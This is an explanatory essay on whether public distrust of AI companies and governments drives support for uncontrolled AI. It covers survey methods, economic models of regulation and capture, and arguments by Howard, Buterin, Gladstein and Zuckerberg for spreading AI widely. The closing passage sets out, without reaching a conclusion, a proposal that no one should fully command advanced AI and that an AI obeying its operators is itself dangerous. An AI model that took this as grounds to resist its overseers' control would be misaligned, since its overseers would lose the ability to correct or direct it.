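# Does distrust of those who control AI lead the public to prefer uncontrolled AI?

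## Who controls AI, and what uncontrolled AI can mean

A small number of companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments and international bodies are still deciding how much authority to claim over them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, found general support for regulating AI but low to middling trust in the companies and governments that would have to do it. In the United States in 2026, most adults likewise lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (67%) and in companies to develop and use it responsibly (59%), according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Yet in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66%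 wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

Some people who distrust those who control AI may want a new regulator, or tighter rules for existing institutions. Others may decide that AI is safer if nobody controls it. They usually worry about capture, in which a narrow interest (a firm, a faction, a ruler) takes over a controlling institution and uses it for its own ends. Someone who expects capture has a reason to oppose a powerful AI agency even if they fear AI itself, because whoever takes over the agency also gains its powers.

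### The controllers at the end of 2026

In this debate, a controller is any company, government or international body that can decide how developers build and release advanced AI or how others may use it.

Companies hold the most direct power over AI because they choose which systems to train, when to release them and on what terms. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

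Governments can override company decisions by law. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024. Members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, a preference the vice president has praised (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October the president announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which will reach out to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The federal government can also use a law or order to stop US states from making their own AI rules, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year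 preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that would do this.

International bodies can so far do little more than convene and advise. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In July the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which GDN Online noted was never meant to produce a treaty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" and demanded that AI companies answer for their products as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

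AI can have a controller without an oversight regime (a set of rules and institutions that check and constrain AI developers and users). For example, a company that alone decides when its model is safe to release controls the model without oversight.

### Three meanings of uncontrolled AI

People who talk about uncontrolled AI may have any of three quite different situations in mind.

Uncontrolled AI can mean AI without binding rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a committee of each board of directors to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump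 called the accord "morally binding". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, no court can enforce it, although its text leaves room for later laws. So if a company drops its auditor, the accord itself gives the public no legal remedy. AI of this kind still has an owner who can change it or switch it off.

Copies of an AI system can spread so widely that nobody can restrict it any longer. Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, for instance by training it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The Chinese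 company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and after that neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could have recalled the copies. Authorities can still punish people who misuse a copy, but they have to find and stop them one at a time.

Decentralised AI takes the same idea further by having many independent parties build or run the system, with no single owner. They often coordinate through a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in agreement and that can be used to pay participants for their computing power without a central office. An open-weight model still has a developer, who may keep the next version private, but a fully decentralised project would have no such developer for a government to regulate or a faction to capture.

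The last meaning of uncontrolled AI is AI that decides in place of officials. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella fits this meaning only partly, because Rama's government remained responsible for it. If it fit fully, no minister could overturn its choice of contractor.

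A person can favour one of these and reject the others. A programmer who relies on open-weight models may want heavy penalties for fraud committed with them and strongly oppose letting software award public contracts. An AI executive can oppose every binding rule and still guard the company's weights closely, because they are its most valuable property. A citizen tired of bribery may want an AI system to choose contractors and, for the same reason, want strict laws on who may alter it and no freely modified copies used in its place.

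Survey questions often don't separate these positions. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That answer is hard to reconcile with handing officials' decisions to AI, but less so with open weights, whose supporters can reply that a person running a private copy is a human in control.

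### The hypothesis and its rival

The claim that distrust leads people towards uncontrolled AI needs a form that evidence could contradict. It is this: among people who are equally worried about AI, those who distrust the controllers more should favour an uncontrolled option more. In symbols, let *U* stand for a person's support for one uncontrolled option, *D* for distrust of the controllers and *W* for worry about AI, and fit

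*U* = *a* + *bD* + *cW*

to survey answers. The hypothesis requires *b* to be positive.

The rival hypothesis is that distrust makes people want stricter control, or control by someone else. If that is right, *b* should be zero or negative, and distrust should be associated with more support for measures such as outside audits or a new independent agency. Theories of regulation give reasons to expect either result.

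The comparison has to hold worry about AI constant because worry can drive both distrust and support for strict rules. A person who thinks AI may end in catastrophe is likely to distrust the companies building it and also to want a ban. If an analysis pools such people with the unconcerned, distrust will appear to increase demand for strict rules even if it reduces that demand among equally worried people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but respondents worried far more about people using AI to harm others. Fear of misuse can lead people to favor either more or less control, since someone worried about criminals has a reason to restrict access to powerful models, while someone worried about rulers or billionaires has a reason to make them widely available.

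It also matters whom people distrust. Someone who distrusts the government but trusts the companies may well oppose binding rules, but that person is choosing company control rather than no control. A fair test therefore needs separate measures of trust in each controller and of support for each uncontrolled option, since distrust might raise support for open weights while lowering support for leaving companies unregulated.

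Some people will also support an uncontrolled option as a hedge. A person may want a strong and honest regulator above all, but doubt that one will appear, and so support open weights in case the wrong people gain control of the regulator. This person supports both open weights and regulation, so a survey question that treats the two as opposites will misclassify their view.

Navigator Research's October poll offers only limited support for the rival hypothesis, because its question assumed that AI would be regulated. Asked to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% of respondents included independent experts from outside government and industry, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. Only 17% trusted none of those listed. Respondents who would rather see AI spread beyond anyone's control could express that only by choosing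 none, an answer also open to those who wanted tough regulation but had lost hope of finding anyone fit to do it.

### How to read the evidence

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating two common attitudes as if they were linked. Take an invented population of 100 people in which 60 distrust the controllers and 30 want companies to release their models' weights freely. Those totals are compatible with three very different situations:

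| | Supporters among the 60 who distrust | Supporters among the 40 who trust |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 18 (30%) | 12 (30%) |
| Distrust goes with more support | 27 (45%) | 3 (8%) |
| Distrust goes with less support | 12 (20%) | 18 (45%) |

A press release that gave only the totals, 60% and 30%, would be identical for every row. To tell the rows apart, a researcher needs each person's answers to both questions.

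If Pew Research Center's 67% who lack confidence in the government and Navigator Research's 66% who want more regulation came from a single population, at least 33% of adults (67 + 66 − 100) would hold both views. At most 18% of those lacking confidence (12 out of 67) could want less regulation. These figures are rough because the two polls used different samples about eight months apart, but they suggest that people who distrust the government seldom want less regulation. They do not refute the hypothesis, because the 12% who want less regulation could all distrust the government.

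How far a survey's results can be generalised depends on its sample. According to Dreksler and colleagues, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. The margin grows quickly for subgroups. If 12% of that sample favours fewer rules, the group has 120 members, and any percentage about them is uncertain by up to 9 points either way. Only 18% of the 112 studies that the review examined for sampling method used random samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments to make them resemble the population. In online polls that people join by choice, between 4% and 7% of respondents give bogus answers that lean towards approval, so an option for uncontrolled AI that gets 6% support in such a poll may have hardly any real supporters.

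Few people have a settled opinion on model weights, so a "don't know" option matters more than usual. Only 11% of the AI questions in the database behind the review offered one. Two polls on the speed of AI development suggest how leaving it out affects results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February and let them answer "not sure". In that poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. The October figures that Ortutay and Sanders reported were 64%, 27% and 8%, in the same order, which leaves almost nobody undecided. The polls are only loosely comparable because their dates and wording differ, but the lack of a "not sure" option could explain most of the gap. The share answering "too slowly" was four times as high in the October poll, a large difference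 for an opinion so few people hold.

A leading preamble, which is a statement before the question that pushes towards one answer, can bias results even more. If an interviewer first explains that a handful of companies could use AI to seize power, and then asks whether everybody should have access to the strongest models, the result measures how people respond to that argument. Dreksler and colleagues warn that later writers often quote such results without mentioning the preamble. The order of questions can have a similar effect. Asking several questions about corrupt officials may itself create a link between distrust and the answer that follows.

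A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between stated alternatives. It is useful for finding out which of two options people dislike less, but it is a poor guide to what they want. For example, someone who favours an agency independent of the president cannot answer accurately if the only choices are "government control" and "free for everyone".

A poll's sponsor can influence which questions are asked and which results are published. Organisations with a stake in the outcome can publish only the favourable numbers. Navigator Research, for example, publishes "message guidance" as well as polls, which is a reason to read its questions before its headlines.

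In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features the researcher varies at random. One proposal might combine a federal agency, compulsory audits and a ban on open weights, while the other might combine an expert board, no audits and permission to release open weights. Across many such pairs, the researcher can measure each feature's separate effect by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it. If the researcher measures trust beforehand, they can also check whether allowing open weights attracts distrustful respondents more than trusting ones. Respondents usually have to choose one proposal even if they dislike both, so the method measures only relative preference.

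Even if distrustful respondents clearly favored open weights more than trusting respondents did, this would not show that distrust caused the preference, since a general dislike of authority could produce both. To test whether distrust is the cause, a researcher has to change trust itself. For instance, the researcher could give a random half of the sample a true account of a regulator that came to be controlled by the industry it supervised, then ask everyone the same question about AI.

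## Theory: when distrust raises the demand for control and when it lowers it

Economists have studied how distrust affects support for regulation in other industries, and their most influential answer goes against the hypothesis. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that people in low-trust countries want more government intervention, even though they know their governments are corrupt. The paper explains this with a model of a society whose members have good reason to distrust one another.

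### Why people may want control from a corrupt government

Each person in the model becomes civic or uncivic, depending on the values their family teaches. Later they can do routine work, which harms nobody and adds nothing to output, or start a business. A business earns its owner between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. An uncivic owner's business also does damage of *e*, which is greater than 1, for example through pollution or dangerous products. Civic owners do no damage and earn a tiny bonus.

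People then vote on whether officials should restrict who may open a business. The officials come from the same population, so they are as honest as everyone else, and they cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. A civic official turns everybody away. An uncivic official lets in anyone who pays a bribe, which civic applicants refuse to do. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, because a higher one would drive away too many payers. So only uncivic applicants who expect to earn more than 1/2 get in.

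Let *α* be the civic share of the population. Ignoring the tiny bonus, society's output net of damage is

*A* = 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e* without regulation, and

*R* = (1 − *α*)²(3/4 − *e*)/2 with regulation.

Every uncivic owner does damage if there is no regulation. Under regulation, a harmful business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official, which is why (1 − *α*) is squared. Only half of those owners earn enough to pay the bribe.

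Suppose each uncivic business does damage of 2. If everyone is uncivic, regulation raises output from −1.5 to about −0.6. Every official is corrupt, but their bribes still keep out half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban on private business would raise output to 0, so these voters want even more control than they have. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." If everyone is civic, regulation lowers output from 0.5 to 0. With these numbers, regulation is the better choice once more than about 27% of people are uncivic.

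The vote also affects which kind of person does better. Without regulation, civic people do slightly better because of their bonus. With regulation, uncivic people do better because they can pay bribes to open a business and collect bribes when they serve as officials. A mostly civic society therefore votes against regulation and becomes fully civic, while a society with many uncivic people votes for it and ends up heavily regulated, with no civic people. Both outcomes are stable because if a few people change type, they soon have a reason to change back.

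### What the data show

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust with the World Values Survey, a series of international polls that asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful. Across 57 countries, the share who chose caution explained about a third of the variation in the number of official steps needed to open a business, but only 11% of the variation in how rigid employment law was. In a 2009 working paper of the same title, they also found that low-trust countries had more price controls and stricter minimum-wage rules.

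Countries differ in many other ways, so comparisons between people within the same country are more informative. Aghion and colleagues looked at support for giving the government more responsibility, on a ten-point scale, in samples of roughly 64,000 to 75,000 people. The effects were small: people who distrusted others scored 0.16 points higher than those who did not, and people who distrusted companies scored 0.20 points higher. Distrust of civil servants made a difference of only 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. This last result matters most for AI because civil servants are possible controllers of it. There is no sign here that distrusting them reduces demand for control, but the result doesn't show that it raises demand either.

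A 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries supports the model more directly. People who distrusted the government were about 3 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 points more likely to say so.

These correlations leave open whether distrust causes demand for regulation. Settling that would require something that changes trust without affecting regulation in any other way. Aghion and colleagues considered several candidates and rejected them all. They rejected colonial history, for instance, because European settlers brought both their legal systems and their beliefs. The researchers call their evidence "consistent with, if not proving" an effect of distrust on regulation. The link also disappears among poor countries, partly because some formerly communist countries had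 high distrust and little regulation. The researchers reply that the formerly communist countries were still in transition, which is plausible but makes the model harder to refute.

Policy can also affect trust. After communism collapsed, governments gave up much of their control over societies where trust was already low. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in these countries than in established market economies. The belief that competition is harmful also rose more, by half a point on a ten-point scale. The model implies both changes. However, distrust of other people rose by only 2.5 percentage points more, which could be due to chance, and the economic hardship of those years may have worsened attitudes by itself.

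People may also lose trust in a government because they dislike its rules. Daniele, Martinangeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Externalities and the Erosion of Trust* by prompting some respondents in four European countries to think hard about the pandemic after the first Covid-19 lockdowns. Those who were not very worried about the virus mainly lost trust in institutions, while worried respondents lost more trust in other people. Similarly, someone who finds AI rules intrusive may come to distrust the government that made them. Distrustful people would then favour fewer rules in a survey, but their dislike of the rules would have caused their distrust. Comparing people who are equally worried about AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because they can still disagree about rules.

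### Distrust of companies and distrust of the state

People who distrust strangers tend to distrust officials as well, which should make regulation less attractive to them. So Pitlik and Kouba (2014), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, argued that the gap between trust in the state and trust in companies determines how much intervention people want. They measured support for intervention with an index from 0 to 1, based on three questions about state ownership of business, government responsibility and competition. The answers came from more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries between 1990 and 2008.

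Scores on this index depended on the gap between a person's confidence in the state and their confidence in companies. Trust in strangers had no measurable effect by itself. Someone with full confidence in the state and none in companies scored about 0.14 higher than someone with the opposite views, a substantial difference on an index that averages 0.38. The gap also mattered among people who did not trust strangers, but only about half as much as among those who did. A distrustful person who has even less faith in the state than in companies may therefore want less regulation. Pitlik and Kouba present this as contradicting the claim by Aghion and colleagues that distrustful people always want more.

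When Pitlik and Kouba analyzed the two parts of the gap separately, confidence in companies had about six times as strong a link with the index as confidence in the state, whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero. This suggests that low trust in government would do little to turn people against AI rules as long as they also distrust AI companies.

Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...*, found the same imbalance in a much wider set of 113 countries, analyzing each of 289 national surveys separately. People with more confidence in companies generally wanted less regulation. People with more confidence in the government wanted more regulation in 57 surveys and less in 66, with no clear difference in the other 166. Research on AI has also found that trust in government does not predict support for regulation.

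Czeglédi considers two explanations. People may weigh the failures of companies against those of governments, in which case both kinds of trust should matter. Or they may see what companies do wrong and overlook what a government might do wrong when it steps in, a mistake that economists call the nirvana fallacy. His results fit the nirvana fallacy better. If people weighed both kinds of failure, their trust in companies should matter more where government works well, because regulation is a better remedy there. But how much it mattered varied more with how individualistic a country's culture was than with the quality of its government.

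This is a problem for the hypothesis, which depends on people taking government failure seriously. If most voters overlook it, fear of capture may influence activists and specialists but hardly affect national polls. But the survey questions were about business and welfare in general, and people may think harder about government failure when the government would control a technology as powerful as advanced AI.

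An average effect near zero can also hide strong effects in opposite directions. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention. Distrust might therefore lead some people to want very strict control of AI and others to want none.

### When the risk of capture changes the choice

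In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the worst a corrupt official can do is let a harmful business open in return for a bribe. People who fear the capture of an AI agency often fear something worse. Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) account for this danger in *The New Comparative Economics* by adding up two kinds of loss. One is harm that private parties do to each other, such as fraud, theft and monopoly pricing. The other is harm done through the state, such as when regulators help established firms keep out competitors. A state with more power to prevent private harm also has more power that can be abused, so the best arrangement is the one with the smallest total loss.

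In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001), Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that having no rules may be best where the powerful can very easily bribe or intimidate those who enforce the law. Regulation works best where enforcement is somewhat harder to corrupt, and lawsuits work best where it is hardest to corrupt.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's historical case, people responded to capture by asking for a new controller. In the late nineteenth century, large American companies influenced courts with better lawyers, political pressure and bribes. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% received nothing. Between 1887 and 1917, the public and populist politicians pushed for regulators to take over much of the courts' work. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that this made sense because regulators were harder to corrupt. When a company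 faces a rare but very large court payment, it has reason to spend a great deal to influence the judge.

An invented example shows how the risk of capture can reverse a person's choice. Suppose that a controller of AI costs society 5 if nobody captures it and 100 if somebody does. Having no controller, because AI has no binding rules or has spread too widely to restrict, has an expected cost of 20. If *p* is the chance of capture, control has an expected cost of

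100*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 95*p*.

No control has an expected loss of 20, so it looks better than control at a 30% chance of capture, when control's expected loss is 33.5, but worse at 10%, when it is 14.5. The two options are equal when 5 + 95*p* = 20, at a chance of about 16%. Two people who agree about every danger of AI can therefore want opposite policies because one thinks capture is three times as likely. But someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 12% has become much more distrustful and still prefers control.

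The switching point also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If the harm from having no control were 50 instead of 20, people would accept control up to a 47% chance of capture. If it stayed at 20 but the harm from capture were 1,000, they would reject control at any chance above 1.5%. Worry about AI itself therefore makes people more willing to accept a risky controller, while worry about tyranny makes them less willing. The example assumes that the harm from having no control is 20, but the size of that harm is what is disputed in moral and strategic arguments for spreading AI widely.

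People can also choose to divide control among several institutions. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows mathematically that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) reaches a similar result for risky industries when one body monitors firms before accidents and another investigates afterwards. Both results are theoretical, so they show how division could work but not how often it does.

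In the invented example, suppose that two institutions must agree before anyone can use the controller's powers, and that the extra work raises the cost of honest control from 5 to 8. Each institution has a 30% chance of capture. If the two risks are independent, a faction has a 9% chance of capturing both. The chance is higher if capturing one makes it easier to capture the other. The last row of the table uses a 50% chance that a faction holding one institution takes the other.

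| Option | Chance that a faction gains the powers | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | No powers to gain | 20 |
| One controller | 30% | 33.5 |
| Two controllers, independent risks | 9% | 16.3 |
| Two controllers, linked risks | 15% | 21.8 |

Someone who prefers no control to control by a single agency may prefer to either one a system in which two institutions must agree before acting, but only if the institutions are independent enough. Two agencies whose heads answer to the same president may offer little more protection than one. Divided control also makes enforcement easier to block, because a company that wants to stop it needs to capture only one of the two institutions. If each has an independent 30% risk of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 51%.

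### What each account predicts

These accounts lead to different expectations about AI:

| Account | Surveys | Experiments | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of others creates demand for control (Aghion and colleagues) | People who distrust others want stricter AI rules, even if they think the government is corrupt | Examples of dishonest AI developers raise support for rules, and examples of corrupt officials do not lower it | Company scandals lead to new rules even when few voters trust the government |
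| The gap in trust decides (Pitlik and Kouba) | Support for rules is highest among people who trust the state more than AI companies | Bad news about companies raises support for rules, and bad news about regulators lowers it | Voters turn against rules if they come to trust the state less than the companies |
| People overlook government failure (Czeglédi) | Trust in companies predicts support for rules, and trust in government does not | Only news about companies changes support | Warnings about capture persuade few voters |
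| Fear of capture outweighs fear of AI (the invented example) | People who think capture likely support open weights or an absence of binding rules, unless they are very worried about AI | A true story of capture raises support for open weights, but less so when divided control is an option | Opponents of a single powerful agency accept one with divided powers |

The effect of bad news about regulators is the most useful test, because the accounts' predictions differ most clearly there. Researchers should also check whether support changes suddenly at some level of distrust, because the equation *U* = *a* + *bD* + *cW* gives each extra unit of distrust the same effect. If people choose as in the invented example, most increases in distrust change nothing and a few reverse the choice, so the average effect could be small even if the effect is large among people close to the switching point.

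Predictions also depend on which kind of uncontrolled AI a survey asks about. If distrust of other people drives opinion, it should reduce support for open-weight models, which give strangers powerful tools. The same distrust could increase support for letting AI decide in place of officials. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, voters want strict control even though the only officials available to enforce it take bribes. Such voters might prefer software that took no bribes.

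## The case for spreading AI widely as protection against capture, and the replies

How much risk of capture people should accept depends on how bad things would be with no controller. Some writers argue that having no controller would be less harmful than supporters of control fear, because people are safer when many of them have powerful AI. Their essays give reasons that a distrustful member of the public might share, though they are not evidence of what the public thinks.

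### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, attacked a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable AI models, with a regulator or a licensing system to enforce them. Many of the paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, because anyone who has its weights can retrain it for another purpose.
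2. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the weights from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with the weights then have far more power than people with the chatbot. They can also use the model to build better ones, so the gap grows.
4. Those who most want power will get the weights anyway. They can train their own model, steal one, or take jobs at the companies and agencies in charge.
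5. It is therefore safer to let everyone have the weights.

Howard adds that a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, which would give every faction a reason to capture it.

Howard's claim about theft can also weaken his case. If only rich companies, governments and criminals obtain stolen weights, licensing leaves ordinary people at their mercy. But he also expects hackers to share the weights on hidden websites. Licensing would then fail to contain AI, but it would not concentrate power for long.

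The case for spreading AI widely also relies on people using it well. Howard says most will use it to create and protect, and he points to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and which anyone can inspect for flaws. But even if nearly everyone means well, the outcome depends on how much damage the few others can do before anyone stops them.

Howard would still regulate what people do with AI models, mainly by holding those people liable for harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and the riskiest connections would need safety checks first.

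### Buterin's condition: defence must be easier than attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares Howard's fear of central control but thinks that spreading AI is not enough. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, objected to "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His *d/acc* (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to central authorities. He imagines a city that ends an outbreak of a new virus with air filters, pocket tests and vaccine instructions that anyone can use, even though only 60% of people follow the basic advice.

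Buterin puts defence first because he thinks free and decentralised societies do badly when attack is easy. They tend to fall into a war of all against all until the strongest party rules. If he is right, people who spread powerful AI and neglect defence may get a catastrophe, or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power, which is the kind of rule that spreading AI was supposed to prevent.

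He also thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves. During the Covid pandemic, for example, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI disaster, and safety laws usually exempt them.

In case very dangerous AI arrives soon, Buterin supports legal liability and, if that is too weak, a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's machines and keep their own running. He was still calling for such a "pause button" in December 2025, when he rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a moratorium on data centres,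 according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

This design makes capture less attractive, because a faction that seized the button would gain little beyond the ability to stop everyone, including itself. It can still be abused. Suppose each of the three bodies has an independent 30% chance of being captured. A faction that wanted to block a necessary pause would have to capture all three, and the chance of all three being captured is about 3%. A faction that wanted to halt AI for its own reasons would need only one, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 66%. Buterin's proposal therefore protects well against reckless development but poorly against needless stoppages.

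### Gladstein's dissidents and Zuckerberg's lawyers

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists in AI with the Human Rights Foundation, bases his case for open-weight AI on the needs of people whose rulers already abuse their power. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), he describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers. Her government can demand them from the company, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, her questions never leave it. She also doesn't need a bank card, which companies usually require and billions of people lack. Gladstein welcomes an industry letter in favour of open weights, and he reports that activists have used AI to build tools for organising protests and for communicating when the internet goes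 down.

His argument is easier to accept than Howard's because it doesn't depend on a forecast about superhuman AI. No oversight regime in a dictatorship will protect this dissident from the dictator. But she only needs a model good enough for her work, which may be much weaker than the most powerful one, so the argument doesn't justify releasing every model. The police can also download the weights. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants they need, so many activists will still depend on someone else's computers.

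Mark Zuckerberg made the case for spreading AI widely in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. The example works because the two lawyers' skills offset each other and neither lawyer can destroy the court. Releasing a virus is different because millions of people with excellent AI advisers could still fall ill before a vaccine was ready.

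Zuckerberg promises to release some open models, but much of what he proposes is access to Meta's servers. Meta would remain a controller because it could change the terms or withdraw the service. He also plans a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. If it worked, it would weaken Gladstein's claim that only a local model can protect a dissident. But the dissident would have to trust Meta's account of the private mode and hope that her government didn't block the service.

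### A release is permanent

A company that releases a model's weights can't reverse the decision, because nobody can recall the copies. If it withholds them, it can still release them later, so there is value in waiting for more information.

Suppose that releasing a new model has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. Releasing it now has an expected value of −1. If a year of testing would show which case is true but reduce the benefit to 8, waiting has an expected value of 7.2, because the company would release the model only if it was safe.

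Howard replies that central control may be permanent too. Whoever holds the model during the year of testing could use it to gain a hold on power that nobody can break. If that harm is also set at 100, waiting is better only while the probability of such a takeover stays below about 8%. A year of testing by a closely supervised company might meet that condition, but an open-ended monopoly might not. Howard cites leaded petrol as a warning that a bad policy can last for decades when somebody profits from it. That policy did eventually end, but AI could give the people in charge better means of keeping their position than the makers of leaded petrol had.

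### Weights without computing power

People with the same model weights can still have unequal power, because some can run far more copies. If a group of activists can afford to run 10 copies of an open-weight model and the interior ministry can afford 100,000, the ministry has 10,000 times as much capacity. A new version that doubles what each copy can do would leave that ratio unchanged. It would help the activists if they needed a private adviser, but it would not make them any better able to outwit the ministry.

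The growth of the strongest AI systems makes this problem worse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says that developers make AI more intelligent mainly by using more computing power, data and electricity, so these systems are moving into ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford them may keep most of the economic value. In 2023 Howard hoped that volunteers could avoid this by pooling their machines, since more of the world's graphics chips were then running games than AI. By the end of 2025 Buterin warned that economies of scale had outgrown the forces that used to limit them. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that he wanted to make the spread of technology mandatory.

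Zuckerberg concedes an even larger difficulty, which is that once AI can improve itself, one system using a fraction of the world's computing power could outweigh everyone else combined. To prevent this, he proposes that Meta, other leading developers and cloud companies build enough computing power and commit most of it to individuals' goals. The public's safety would then depend on a handful of companies keeping their word, and people who distrust those companies want to avoid that dependence.

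Advocates of open weights can reply that some power is better than none. Citizens with rifles can't defeat an army, but they can inflict losses on a government that oppresses them. This comparison holds only if the government still has something to lose by oppressing them. It has much less to lose if machines do the policing and the economy no longer needs the citizens' work.

### Dangerous capabilities in many hands

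Spreading AI reduces the chance that one holder dominates everyone else, but it increases the number of people who could do something terrible. Suppose that a million people can run a model capable of designing a deadly virus, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If ten organisations held the model instead, and each had a 1% chance, the figure would be about 10%. If defences stopped 99 attacks out of 100, the chance of a disaster with a million holders would fall to about 1%, and someone who feared tyranny might gladly accept that risk.

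People who favour concentrated enforcement doubt that such a defence will exist for every weapon AI could invent. They add that nuclear deterrence has worked among a few states, but the threat of retaliation may not stop thousands of weapon holders, some of them terrorists. Governments could instead control the ingredients of weapons, but if these were cheap and common, inspectors might have to watch every laboratory. Restricting the most powerful AI could then be less intrusive.

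Howard, by contrast, thinks securing the devices that could make a pathogen, such as DNA printers, would be a large job but a much smaller one than enforcing a ban on training AI models. People can train models on ordinary computers connected over the internet, so he thinks a government could enforce a ban only by watching everyone's machines. Buterin's pause button would apply only to industrial chips, so it would avoid home surveillance. However, he expects a task that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop about five years later, so the pause could only provide extra time.

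Zuckerberg also prefers to control physical materials. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he says the strategy should change if harmful examples appear. That plan is workable for a service on Meta's servers, but for an open-weight model the change would come too late, because the copies that caused the harm would still be in circulation.

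If some enforcement is necessary, that is a reason not to let AI spread without limit, but it doesn't settle how many people should share control. Instead of one person being in charge of enforcement, a legislature could, for instance, set the goals of a few powerful AI systems and require several institutions to approve their use.

### AI that nobody fully commands

A more radical proposal is that no one should have full command of the most advanced AI, not even an elected government. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Researchers often call an AI "aligned" if it tries to do what its operators want, and the proposal treats that obedience as a danger in itself:

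1. An obedient AGI would give its operators more power than any existing weapon or surveillance system.
2. Laws could not reliably restrain them, because the AGI would follow its operators even when they broke the law.
3. Operators can become corrupt, and new ones can replace them, so the danger lasts as long as the AGI does.
4. Someone will therefore almost certainly abuse it in the end.
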